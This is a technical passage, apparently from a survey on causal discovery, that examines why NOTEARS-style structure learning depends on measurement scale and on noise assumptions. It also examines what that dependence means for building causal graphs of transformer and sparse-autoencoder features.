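Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) show in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that, for B = wA + e, this rule gives the right answer exactly when (1 − w²)Var(A) is less than Var(e). The example fails this condition because 0.75 is not less than 0.25. The rule is always right when Var(e) is at least as large as Var(A), which is often true or nearly true in simulated data.

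### Assumptions that determine direction

#### Equal, known or increasing noise variances

If all noise terms have the same variance, then in the two-variable case the effect always varies more than its cause, because it has equally large noise plus the variation that comes from the cause. Least squares therefore picks the correct direction. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that a linear Gaussian DAG of any size is identifiable when the noise variances are equal or known.

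If the noise variances are known, the fix is to divide each variable's squared error by its noise variance. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, describe this correction, which Loh and Bühlmann had proposed. In the example, the weighted error is then 1/1 + 0.25/0.25 = 2 for the true arrow and 0.5/0.25 + 0.5/1 = 2.5 for the false one. But the variances have to come from outside the data. Estimating them from the regressions means comparing the products of the residual variances, which are equal for the true arrow (1 × 0.25) and the false one (0.5 × 0.5).

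Park (2020) weakened the condition. According to Reisach and colleagues, noise variances only need to never decrease along the graph. In the example, the variances fall from 1 to 0.25, which violates this condition. Doubling B raises its noise variance to 1, which satisfies the condition, so least squares finds the true arrow in the second row of the table.

Network features give little reason to expect any of this. Their scale is partly a convention. An SAE reconstructs activations from the products $f_i(x)\,v_i$, so doubling $f_i$ and halving $v_i$ gives the same reconstruction. Similarly, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights quadruples the neuron's variance but leaves the network's output unchanged. SAE training usually fixes the length of each $v_i$, which removes the SAE's scale ambiguity but doesn't make the unexplained variances equal.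 Variance might still grow from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. A variance-based method could then recover the order of the layers, but the architecture already supplies that order.

#### Non-Gaussian noise

LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, doesn't depend on scale. Suppose that A in the example is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that e is independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The variances are as before, and B is 1, 0 or −1. Regressing B on A leaves the residual e, which is independent of A. Regressing A on B gives a slope of 1 and the residual A − B, which is 0 when B is 1 or −1, and +1 or −1 when B is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with B but depends on it, so only A → B is compatible with independent noise. With Gaussian noise, the test couldn't identify the direction, because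 uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent.

For larger graphs, Harada and Fujisawa explain how LiNGAM uses independent component analysis (ICA), a technique for separating mixed signals. In matrix form the model is $z = (I - W^T)x$, where $x$ holds the variables and $z$ their noise terms. ICA finds the matrix that recovers $z$ from $x$, but only up to the order and scale of its rows. Acyclicity resolves both ambiguities because, for a DAG, only one ordering of the rows leaves no zeros on the diagonal, and dividing each row by its diagonal entry then gives $I - W^T$. Acyclicity therefore helps determine direction in LiNGAM, together with the non-Gaussian noise.

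NOTEARS cannot use this information, because its squared error depends on the data only through variances and covariances. On the plus-or-minus-one data, it would again return B → A.

Harada and Fujisawa consider equal variances a much stronger assumption about real-world data than non-Gaussian noise. SAE features seem to suit LiNGAM's assumption of non-Gaussian noise, since their distributions are far from Gaussian, with zeros on most inputs and positive values on a few. But LiNGAM also requires linear equations, noise that is independent of the causes, and no hidden common causes.

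#### Nonlinear equations with additive noise

Nonlinearity can reveal direction in a similar way. Suppose B = f(A) + e, where f is nonlinear and e is independent of A. Then, except for some special combinations of function and noise, no equation A = g(B) + e′ has noise e′ that is independent of B. This holds even when e is Gaussian. Reisach and colleagues credit this result to Hoyer and colleagues, and they credit Zhang and Hyvärinen with extending it to models that apply a further nonlinear function to f(A) + e.

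Neural networks contain many nonlinear functions, so the nonlinearity part of the assumption is easy to accept. But NOTEARS-MLP doesn't test whether residuals are independent. It fits the nonlinear equations by least squares, and Kaiser and Sipos note that it therefore has the same problem with scale as the linear method.

### Settling for an equivalence class

A more modest goal is to recover only the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) proved that a NOTEARS-style method can do this if it uses a different score.

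Deng and colleagues start from linear Gaussian models with arbitrary noise variances. For each ordering of the variables, one set of weights and noise variances reproduces the data exactly, so up to d! models fit equally well for d variables. The chain A → B → C from the agreement circuit has six orderings. Four of them give graphs with two arrows: the chain, its reversal, and the fork A ← B → C, which two orderings share. The two orderings that put B last need all three possible arrows. Deng and colleagues aim for the graphs with the fewest arrows.

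Their score combines the Gaussian likelihood with a penalty that comes close to counting arrows. For a weight t, the penalty is

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda\left(|t| - \dfrac{t^2}{2\delta}\right) & \text{if } |t| < \delta \\[2mm] \lambda\delta/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This penalty rises from zero and then goes flat, so it is the same for all weights larger than δ. The L1 penalty keeps rising and is the same for one weight of 2 as for ten weights of 0.2, so it can favor a graph with more arrows.

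For small enough λ and δ, the probability that the best-scoring graphs are exactly the sparsest ones approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the data are also faithful, these graphs make up the true Markov equivalence class. Deng and colleagues extended both results to nonlinear and non-Gaussian models, provided that only finitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution and that the likelihood meets some technical conditions. For Gaussian data they also proved that rescaling the variables doesn't change which graphs score best.

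This fixes the statistical fault in least squares, but its output may still leave the direction of many arrows undetermined. For two connected Gaussian variables, A → B and B → A get the same score in any units. For the agreement chain, the three two-arrow graphs also get the same score.

The theorems also assume that the optimizer finds the global optimum. Deng and colleagues ran the optimization on a three-node fork from 100,000 random starting points and typically got very close to the global optimum. On graphs with 50 nodes, standardizing the data made their results somewhat worse, although in theory it should have no effect. They attribute the decline to harder optimization.

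### An activation has no noise of its own

All these results assume that each variable has its own source of noise. A network's activation has no such source, since it is a fixed function of earlier activations. If a regression leaves a residual, it either used the wrong kind of function or left out some inputs.

#### The wrong kind of function

Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B be a ReLU neuron that computes max(A, 0). The best straight line for predicting B from A has slope 0.5 and leaves residuals of 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6 for A = −1, 0 and 1. These are uncorrelated with A, as least-squares residuals always are, but A determines them. Predicting A from B leaves a residual of −0.5 or 0.5 when B is 0, and zero when B is 1. The residuals depend on the predictor in both directions, so a method like LiNGAM, which relies on independent residuals, has no sound basis for choosing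 between them.

A least-squares method can still choose the wrong direction when it fits a more flexible function. Suppose NOTEARS-MLP learns the ReLU perfectly. The loss for the true arrow, A → B, is then Var(A) + 0, or about 0.67. The loss for the false arrow, B → A, is Var(B) plus the variance of A that B leaves unexplained, about 0.22 + 0.17 = 0.39. Without a sparsity penalty, the method would choose B → A, although A determines B and not the reverse.

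Even if one activation is a function of another but not the reverse, that asymmetry does not show that an arrow points from the other activation to it. Two neurons in the same MLP block could compute x and max(x, 0) from the same input x. The second would be an exact function of the first without any connection between them.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues showing that the causal direction of a deterministic pair can be found if the function contains no information about the distribution of the cause. This assumption is reasonable when a law of physics acts on an arbitrary input, but much less plausible for a trained network, because training adjusts each layer's weights to the activations it receives. The analysis also excludes linear functions, and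 Yang and colleagues note that observation cannot reveal the direction of a linear deterministic pair.

#### Missing inputs

Suppose features A and U each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, as they might if they respond to similar sentences, and B = 0.5A + 0.5U exactly. If the researcher doesn't record U, regressing B on A gives a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, nearly twice the true weight. The estimate is too high because the missing term 0.5U is not independent of A, so the regression attributes most of its variation to A. More sentences would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 0.9.

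#### Independences that are not in the graph

Determinism also breaks faithfulness. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows this by tracing the PC algorithm on a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. PC is a classical method that deletes the edge between two variables if it finds that they are independent given other variables. Once X is known, Y is constant and gives no further information about Z, so the algorithm deletes the true edge between Y and Z. It also deletes the edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y, and this leaves Z disconnected from both of its causes.

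*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness, and that the usual weaker versions of the assumption also fail. It proposes an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph instead. This search finds the true equivalence class if and only if that class has fewer edges than any other that fits the data. The deterministic chain doesn't meet this condition, because the fork Y ← X → Z fits equally well and also has two edges.

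Li and colleagues found such a pair in US census data, where each respondent's adjusted annual income was the plain annual income times a constant. On 3,000 records, the PC algorithm connected the two incomes to each other but neither of them to age, sex or occupation. Their own method, which limits the exhaustive search to the deterministic variables and their neighbors, linked age and sex to the adjusted income and occupation to the plain one. But it drew the arrow between the two incomes backwards, from the adjusted income to the plain income used to calculate it. This error illustrates why Li and colleagues don't claim to recover directions inside a deterministic group.

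### Copied features

A transformer's architecture produces deterministic pairs of variables. A feature that an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer changes it, so a researcher who records several layers may record the same quantity more than once.

Let A be a feature at one layer, A′ = A the same feature one layer later, and C = 2A′ a feature that reads it. Any equation

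$$C = aA + bA' \quad \text{with} \quad a + b = 2$$

fits perfectly. If a and b are both nonnegative, the L1 cost is |a| + |b| = 2 for every split. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are equally good, and all of them are acyclic. The L1 penalty rules out only splits with opposite signs, such as (3, −1), which costs 4. It also shrinks the total slightly below 2, but that leaves the split just as open. What the optimizer returns depends on where it started and how it moves, and thresholding may then delete one of the two arrows.

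A penalty on squared weights breaks the tie by selecting (1, 1). The arrow-counting penalty of Deng and colleagues selects a single arrow but doesn't distinguish between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The copy also violates their condition that only finitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution, because the weight can be split in infinitely many ways.

The arrow between A and A′ is just as arbitrary. Kaiser and Sipos found that, for an exact linear pair, the variances alone determine the direction NOTEARS returns. If the variances are equal, the direction is random.

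A small change of scale can make the L1 penalty favor the wrong arrow. If the later layer receives A′ = 0.9A and C is still 2A′, an arrow from A′ needs a weight of 2, while an arrow from A needs only 1.8. The penalty therefore selects the arrow from A, although C is computed from A′. Normalizing the predictors, as Yin and colleagues do, makes the two weights equal again.

In practice, copies are rarely exact because the layers in between usually alter a feature a little. Suppose A′ = A + d, where d is small, and C has a residual variance of 1. With the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues recorded, ordinary regression would estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.1 if Var(d) = 0.01, and about 1.1 if Var(d) = 0.0001. The second estimate is too imprecise to be useful when the weights must add up to 2. The same difficulty arises in climate science, where *Causal discovery on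 vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says that near-deterministic relations are to be expected between neighboring grid points.

Determinism does less harm when a variable combines several others. If $V_3 = V_1 + V_2$ and $V_4$ depends on $V_3$ alone, then explaining $V_4$ takes one arrow from $V_3$ or two from $V_1$ and $V_2$, so preferring fewer arrows selects the right explanation. The theorem of Li and colleagues covers this case. It requires $V_4$ to have fewer direct causes inside a deterministic group than the size of the group minus one. That allows one cause in a group of three but none in a copied pair, so the theorem does not cover C. Li and colleagues also list a chain of exact functions among the graphs their method cannot identify, and a feature that passes unchanged through three layers is such a chain.

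For linear models with independent non-Gaussian sources, Yang and colleagues give conditions under which the graph is identifiable even with both deterministic relations and hidden common causes. One of their assumptions is that each effect has at least one source of variation that its direct cause lacks. This allows a feature that is the sum of two independent features but rules out one that copies another. The sources would also have to be independent of one another across sentences, and properties of text such as topic, tense and style rarely are.

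### Components left out of the graph

Causal sufficiency fails whenever an unrecorded component influences two recorded ones. Let U be the unrecorded number signal from the first MLP block of pythia-1b, and let two plural detectors compute A = U + $e_A$ and B = U + $e_B$. If the variances of U, $e_A$ and $e_B$ are 1, 0.25 and 0.5, then Var(A) = 1.25, Var(B) = 1.5 and their covariance is 1. NOTEARS, without the L1 penalty, returns A → B with a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The arrow survives the usual threshold of 0.3, yet overwriting A would leave B unchanged. More data doesn't remove the arrow, and neither does a better acyclicity penalty, because A → B has no cycle.

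Recording every part of the network would solve this in principle, and every part can be recorded, but a graph has to leave out most of the network to be readable. According to Yin and colleagues, a graph of SAE features misses the SAE's error term and the contributions that the residual stream carries past the components in the graph.

The choice of dictionary also affects which common causes are hidden. In experiments by Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*, about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. If an absent feature influences two features in the smaller SAE, it acts as a hidden common cause. A larger dictionary might bring that feature into the graph but would also add many more candidate arrows.

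Yang and colleagues mention extensions of LiNGAM by Hoyer and colleagues and by Salehkaleybar and colleagues that allow for hidden variables. These still require the equations to be linear and each recorded variable to have its own source of variation. A deterministic activation has no such source unless the researcher has left out one of its inputs.

### Regression without a causal theorem

Yin and colleagues make the best case for accepting all of this and still fitting the graph. They state that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity all hold only approximately in a transformer, and they don't appeal to any identifiability theorem. Their sparse regression summarizes which recorded components help predict which later ones. They take the direction of each arrow from the computation order, so the variance rule doesn't affect it. In the example B = 0.5A + e, if A comes from an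 earlier layer, the regression considers only A → B, whatever the units. It finds the correct weight, 0.5 on the original scale and 1.0 if B is doubled.

This removes the problem of direction but not the problems of copies and hidden causes. Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependence will nearly always produce a nonzero weight, and that the L1 penalty filters out weak ones, so the result is a "conservative map" of the strongest dependencies. The first claim is plausible, because although a linear weight can vanish if, for instance, the response is U-shaped, SAE features are never negative, which makes an exactly balanced U unlikely. But "conservative" is too strong if the arrows are supposed to be effects. The penalty removes small weights, and a hidden common cause can easily produce a large one, like the 0.8 between the two detectors. When there are copies, the penalty may also keep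 one of several equivalent arrows and delete the one the network uses.

A graph used to summarize predictive relations only needs to predict well on new sentences, which anyone can check. Researchers can also use it to choose candidate components to patch. Kaiser and Sipos similarly describe the output of NOTEARS as a simple linear model that explains the data. They add that Zheng and colleagues never claimed it was causal, although many later papers treated it as if it were.

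Lin and Liu think that interpretability papers are generally careless about this distinction. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten well-known papers they read had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. A second audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what the full texts contain. Lin and Liu also argue that good test scores can't replace stated assumptions, because "Validation is not identification." In the example with the missing input U, the regression of B on A has a weight of 0.9 and would predict B well on new sentences of the same kind, but overwriting A with a value one unit higher would raise B by only 0.5.

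## Tests on simulated data and the effect of measurement scale

Least squares can find the true graph when all noise terms have the same variance, but it can reverse arrows when the variances differ. The experiments that made NOTEARS popular used noise terms with equal variance. About three years later, other researchers showed how much this mattered.

### The original experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS mainly on simulated data, because only then could they be certain of the true graph. They drew random graphs with 10, 20, 50 or 100 nodes. Some were Erdős-Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an arrow, and others were scale-free graphs, in which a few hubs have many arrows. The arrows' weights were between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel (the last two are skewed), and each dataset had 20 or 1,000 rows.

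The main competitor, a fast greedy search, did nearly as well as NOTEARS on Erdős-Rényi graphs with about two arrows per node. It made many more errors than NOTEARS on scale-free graphs with about four arrows per node, and the gap widened as the graphs grew.

NOTEARS did well with all three kinds of noise, although its score does not depend on the shape of the noise. LiNGAM, which relies on that shape, was so much less accurate that Zheng and colleagues left it out of the reported comparison. In hindsight, these results suggest that NOTEARS inferred the edge directions from some other property of the data.

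On ten-node graphs, NOTEARS came close to the best-scoring graph found by an exact solver, but with only 20 samples that graph was a poor estimate of the truth because there was too little data to determine the weights. On Erdős-Rényi graphs with 20 samples and no L1 penalty, the NOTEARS weights were at a distance of 0.07 from the exact solver's weights, which were at a distance of 3.38 from the true weights. With 1,000 samples, these distances fell to 0.02 and 0.40.

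The results on the one real dataset were much less encouraging. It contains 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and other signaling molecules in human immune cells, and biologists broadly agree on a network of 20 edges among them. NOTEARS returned 16 edges and greedy search 17, and both had an SHD of 22. A graph with no edges would have scored 20. An SHD of 22 also implies that at most seven of the 16 NOTEARS edges were correct in both position and direction.

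### Sorting by variance

Reisach and colleagues found a simple pattern in the simulated data: variance tends to grow along the arrows. They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one:

$$v = \frac{\text{paths with rising variance} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{paths with equal variance})}{\text{all directed paths}}$$

In a chain A → B → C where both weights are 1.5 and every noise term has variance 1, the variables have variances 1, 3.25 and about 8.3. All three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C) lead to a variable with higher variance, so v = 1. If B is recorded in units that make its values a third as large, its variance is 0.36, the path from A to B leads to a variable with lower variance, and v = 2/3. If all three variables have variance 1, v = 1/2, which is also what a random ordering would give on average.

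The usual simulations make varsortability high almost automatically. Two thirds of the weights exceed 1 in absolute value, and in a graph with only two variables, such a weight guarantees that the effect has a higher variance than its cause. Variables later in the causal order also accumulate variance from all their ancestors. These contributions could cancel, but rarely do when the simulation draws each weight independently. In graphs with 10 to 50 nodes, Reisach and colleagues measured an average varsortability above 0.94.

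To test how well a method could do using this pattern alone, they wrote a deliberately crude one called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, with an L1 penalty to remove weak predictors. It has no acyclicity penalty and doesn't search over graphs. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

Reisach and colleagues then standardized the same data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation. Accuracy fell sharply for NOTEARS, the equal-variance version of GOLEM, and a greedy search that used squared error. The learned graphs no longer matched even the Markov equivalence class of the true graph, so the errors went beyond edge directions that no method could have determined. Deng and colleagues later found that NOTEARS, GOLEM and DAGMA did no better on standardized data than a graph without edges.

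Standardization shouldn't hurt methods that don't use scale, such as the PC algorithm and DirectLiNGAM (a later version of LiNGAM). The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances improved on standardized data. Reisach and colleagues attribute this to its first gradient steps, which on raw data are larger for arrows into low-variance variables, and most of those arrows point the wrong way.

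Sorting by variance also works on nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues ordered the variables this way and drew every possible arrow from lower to higher variance. They scored the result by the structural intervention distance, the number of variable pairs for which a graph leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. On dense scale-free graphs, the average was 7.6, compared with 59.5 for a random order.

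Standardized data still contain traces of the simulation. In the chain with weights of 1.5, the correlation between neighbors rises from 0.83 for A and B to 0.94 for B and C, because noise makes up a smaller share of the variance in each successive variable. Reisach and colleagues showed that choosing the direction in which correlations rise recovers the true direction of such chains more often than chance, even though a chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent. A good score on standardized simulations may therefore depend on how the researcher drew the weights.

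### Choosing the graph by choosing the units

Changing the variables' units can change the graph that NOTEARS learns. Kaiser and Sipos demonstrated this with four variables, uniform noise and 1,000 samples. On the raw data, NOTEARS came close to the true weights. After standardization, it reversed the arrow between two of the variables, while DirectLiNGAM found the correct graph on both versions of the data. They then multiplied the fourth variable by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in turn. As its variance grew, it changed from a source, with arrows pointing out, to a sink, with arrows pointing in. They add that rescaling every variable can produce any ordering. They ran these tests without the L1 penalty, so it can't have caused these changes.

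In *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022) rescaled data as an attack to make NOTEARS return a graph they had chosen. They generated 10,000 samples from three-variable chains, forks and colliders, picked a different graph as the target, and rescaled the variables so that variance increased along the target's arrows. When they could rescale every variable, all of their attacks succeeded.

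Rescaling a variable can even add an arrow to the learned graph. In the agreement example, A, B and C all have variance 1 and form a chain with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 between neighbors. Tripling B's values raises its variance to 9. The true chain then has a squared error of 1 + 3.24 + 0.75 = 4.99. A graph in which A and C both point to B, with a further arrow from A to C, has an error of 1 + 0.84 + 2.89 = 4.73, so it scores better under least squares. This graph needs the arrow from A to C because the two are correlated and A's influence no longer reaches C through B.

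An attacker who could rescale only some of the variables succeeded less often. Seng and colleagues reversed a chain in 35% of attempts with a scaling factor of 2 and no L1 penalty, but in only 10% with a factor of 10 and a penalty of 0.1. They tested only three-node graphs, and their general claim about longer chains is a conjecture. Still, an interpretability researcher who chooses how to scale features before running NOTEARS has the same control as an attacker who can rescale every variable, probably without intending to use it.

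### Is variance order the whole explanation?

It is tempting to conclude that NOTEARS merely sorts by variance, but this isn't quite right. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, constructed a three-variable counterexample. With the variables renamed, it is

$$A = z_A, \qquad B = 0.5A + z_B, \qquad C = A + 0.5B + z_C,$$

with noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, so varsortability is 1 and sorting gives the right order. The true graph has a squared error of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. Reversing the arrow between B and C lowers the error to 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.92.

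This happens because least squares compares the variances that remain once A is known. B then has a variance of 1 and C only 0.75, so least squares places C before B. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS, GOLEM and an exhaustive search over all graphs returned the wrong graph every time. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, the true graph can have the best score when varsortability is low.

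Another explanation they offer for the collapse on standardized data is that standardizing makes the noise variances very unequal. In the chain with weights of 1.5, each noise term has variance 1 before standardizing. Afterwards the noise variances are 1, 0.31 and 0.12, so the largest is more than eight times the smallest. In random graphs with 50 nodes and an average degree of 4, this ratio averaged about 2,079. Loh and Bühlmann's guarantee for least squares covers only ratios slightly above 1, and the exact limit depends on how much better the true graph scores than the next best one.

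Ng and colleagues varied the noise ratio from 1 to 1,024 without standardizing the data. NOTEARS and GOLEM got worse as the ratio rose. On 15-node graphs, an exact search that minimized the same squared error also got worse, so a better optimizer would not have helped.

The two explanations are compatible. High varsortability explains why a crude method like sortnregress could match NOTEARS on the benchmarks, while the noise ratio explains more precisely when least squares fails. Under either explanation, the original results provide little evidence about performance on data whose scale is arbitrary.

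The benchmarks also revealed which thresholds would work. NOTEARS deletes weights below 0.3 in absolute value, and no true weight in the standard simulations is smaller than 0.5. When Ng and colleagues shrank the true weights to between 0.125 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 deleted many real arrows even with a million samples. The best threshold depends on the range of the true weights, which nobody knows in advance for a language model's features.

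### When scale is real information

Units aren't always arbitrary. In *Sortability of Time Series Data*, Lohse and Wahl (2024) measured varsortability in physical systems with known causal structure. They adapted the definition to time series by excluding pairs of variables that influence each other in a cycle.

| Data | Varsortability | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear simulations | above 0.94 on average | Reisach and colleagues |
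| Common nonlinear simulations | above 0.71 on average | Reisach and colleagues |
| Protein measurements | 0.57 | Reisach and colleagues |
| Simulated climate series from a 2019 competition | about 0.9 | Lohse and Wahl |
| Causal Chamber (laboratory devices) | 0.78 to 1.0 | Lohse and Wahl |
| Three sections of the Colorado | 0.29 to 0.43 | Lohse and Wahl |
| Danube | 0.07 | Lohse and Wahl |

The Causal Chamber is a set of physical devices built for testing methods like these. In its data, variance rises along the arrows almost as reliably as in the simulations. Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that this is because noise, such as turbulence, builds up with distance from the controls that the experimenter sets. In the river data, which record extreme flows at measuring stations, variance falls downstream. They suggest this may be because a river widens toward its mouth, which dampens extreme flows.

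So scale can carry causal information, but its meaning differs between systems. A method that always draws arrows from low to high variance would get nearly every direction on the Danube wrong. Lohse and Wahl conclude that sorting by variance, in either direction, may be reasonable when there is a physical argument for it, though they concede that someone with such an argument may no longer need causal discovery.

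Even a nearly perfect order excludes only half of all possible arrows, and the regression still has to select edges from the other half. On two Causal Chamber datasets with varsortability of 0.98 and 0.99, the time-series version of sortnregress reached F1 scores of 0.24 and 0.37, where 1 means every edge is right, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 for random orderings.

### What the repairs restore

Most proposed repairs change the score. How much each one helps depends on how it combines the errors of the separate regressions. Let $s_j$ be the standard deviation of what remains of variable j after its regression. Ignoring the penalties, three common scores amount to

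$$\sum_j s_j^2, \qquad \sum_j s_j, \qquad \sum_j \log s_j.$$

NOTEARS uses the sum of squares. The sum of logarithms comes from the Gaussian likelihood with unequal noise variances, and it is the only one of the three scores that ranks graphs the same way whatever units the variables are measured in. Doubling a variable, for example, adds log 2 to the score of every graph.

CoLiDE, which *Concomitant DAG Learning* describes in detail, estimates the noise levels together with the graph. In the version for unequal variances, each variable contributes $s_j^2/(2\sigma_j) + \sigma_j/2$. This is smallest when $\sigma_j = s_j$, where it equals $s_j$, so the total is the plain sum of the $s_j$. The main benefit of this joint estimation is that the right strength for the L1 penalty no longer depends on the unknown noise level. On 200-node graphs with equal noise variances, raising that variance from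 1 to 5 increased DAGMA's average SHD from 100 to 194, while the average for the equal-variance version of CoLiDE rose only from 87 to 106.

CoLiDE still depends on units. With two variables, the sum of standard deviations is also lower when the arrow starts at the variable with less variance. Suppose A causes B, their variances are 1 and 0.5, and their squared correlation is 0.5. The sum is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the true arrow and about 1.41 for the false one. *Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation* (2026) combines this kind of noise estimation with the assumption that no weight is negative.

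The logarithmic score is right in theory, but gradient methods have trouble minimizing it. Ng and colleagues tested the unequal-variance version of GOLEM on 50-node graphs with a million samples. The noise variances differed by at most a factor of 2, and varsortability was 0.97. The average SHD between the estimated and true equivalence classes was 120, while a graph without edges would have scored 50. The PC algorithm scored 1.6 and a fast greedy search 0.6. Switching to a different acyclicity penalty or search strategy did not solve the problem. GOLEM did well when it started from the greedy search's answer, but that answer was already nearly correct.

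Deng and colleagues had better results with a penalty that counts arrows. On ten-node graphs, standardizing the data did not change the method's accuracy, as their theorem predicts. Under Gaussian noise and faithfulness, the method recovers the equivalence class, but not the directions that NOTEARS seemed to find on raw data.

Recovering them takes another source of information, such as non-Gaussian noise. *Learning Non-Gaussian SEMs with Conditional Risk* (2026) reports that NOTIME, a 2025 method, brings LiNGAM's guarantee to gradient-based learning by penalizing dependence among the residuals. But activations don't exactly satisfy LiNGAM's assumptions, and the optimization may be hard. An earlier attempt, NOTEARS-ICA, had an average SHD of 1.9 on 15-node graphs when it correctly assumed equal noise variances. When Ng and colleagues let it estimate the variances, its SHD was 26.4, even with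 a million samples, while DirectLiNGAM's was 1.0.

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) changes how the benchmark data are simulated. It standardizes each variable before computing the variables that depend on it, so that variance can't build up along the graph. NOTEARS did better on these data than on data standardized after simulation, especially in larger linear systems, but it did best on raw data. This fits the noise-ratio explanation, since standardizing after simulation spreads the noise levels much further apart.

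### Variance and depth in a transformer

A transformer resembles the standard simulations in one respect, which is that its layers keep adding to the same running sum. Let x be the value of the residual stream along some fixed direction, and let u be what the next layer adds. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+u) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,u).$$

Each layer increases the variance of the residual stream unless its output cancels part of what is already there. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the length of the residual stream vector in several language models. In GPT-2 XL, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer, which over the model's 48 layers makes the vector roughly 8 times as long and its squared length roughly 70 times as large. Heimersheim and Turner think the most likely reason is that each layer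 normalizes its input, so it is easier for the model to outweigh old information with larger new values than to delete it.

The growth measured in GPT-2 XL is in the length of the residual stream, whereas a least-squares learner responds to variance across inputs. A layer that adds the same vector on every input can make the stream longer without adding any variance. The total variance can also grow while the variance along a particular direction shrinks. Some newer architectures normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the growth rate in GPT-2 XL may not apply to them.

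If variance does grow, least squares could recover the order of the layers from scale alone. Suppose the variance along one direction is 1 at some layer, and each of the next two layers adds an independent amount with variance 0.2, so the three variances are 1, 1.2 and 1.4. The true chain has a squared error of 1.4, compared with about 1.57 for the fork that starts in the middle and 1.74 for the reversed chain. Both NOTEARS and sortnregress would get the order right. After standardizing, all three graphs have the same error of about 1.31, so the score no longer favors the true direction. If a layer instead halved the value it received, the variance would drop to a quarter and least squares would reverse the arrow.

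For SAE features, growth of the residual stream may matter less than how often each feature is active. A feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, always with strength $a$, has variance $a^2p(1-p)$. Suppose an early feature is active on 10% of inputs with strength 2 and contributes to a later, more specific feature, active on 1% of inputs with strength 4. Their variances are 0.36 and about 0.16. In this made-up example, least squares draws the arrow from the later feature to the earlier one, even though the later feature is twice as strong when active. If features generally become more specific with depth, a learner using raw-scale data could get many arrows backwards even in a model whose residual stream grows.

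Preprocessing can change the result again, and each common choice has a different effect:

- Layer normalization, which most transformers apply before each attention or MLP block, rescales each token's vector by the spread of its own entries. Recording activations after this step removes most of the growth in overall length, but individual directions can still differ in variance.
- Researchers often rescale each layer's activations to a common average length before training an SAE. This removes the shared trend with depth while leaving the differences between features in the same layer.
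- Standardizing each feature across inputs sets every variance to 1. It also magnifies rare features. In the example above, an active early feature is worth 3.3 standard deviations and an active late one about 10, so a small number of sentences has a large influence on the regression for the late feature.

Two researchers could therefore run NOTEARS on the same model and the same sentences and get different arrows because they scaled the features differently.

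Computing varsortability requires the true order, which is usually unknown outside simulations, but a transformer's architecture supplies it. A researcher can therefore count how often variance rises from features in earlier layers to features in later ones before learning any graph. Running sortnregress on the same features would show how much of the result follows from variance alone. If NOTEARS recovers the layer order from raw features but not from standardized ones, the order came from the scale of the activations, and agreement with the layer order is no evidence that the individual arrows are right.

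## Which network architectures compute without cycles

NOTEARS returns a graph without cycles from any data, even if two of the variables influence each other. Whether that restriction suits a neural network depends on the network's architecture and on what each node of the graph represents.

A computer carries out a network's operations one after another. If each number it computes has its own node, every arrow runs from an earlier number to a later one, so the graph has no cycles. This is true of any run that finishes, even in a network with feedback. Cycles appear only when one node stands for a quantity that the network computes several times, or for the value that quantity settles on.

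### Feedforward layers and residual connections

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. If the nodes are numbered in computation order, every nonzero weight lies above the diagonal of W. With two inputs (nodes 1 and 2), a hidden unit (node 3) and an output (node 4),

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & w_{13} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & w_{23} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & w_{34} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

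Each arrow leads to a node with a higher number, so there are no closed walks, and h(W) = 0 for all weights.

Knowing the order of the nodes is much more informative than knowing only that there are no cycles. On six nodes, for example, less than 1% of DAGs (32,768) fit a given order.

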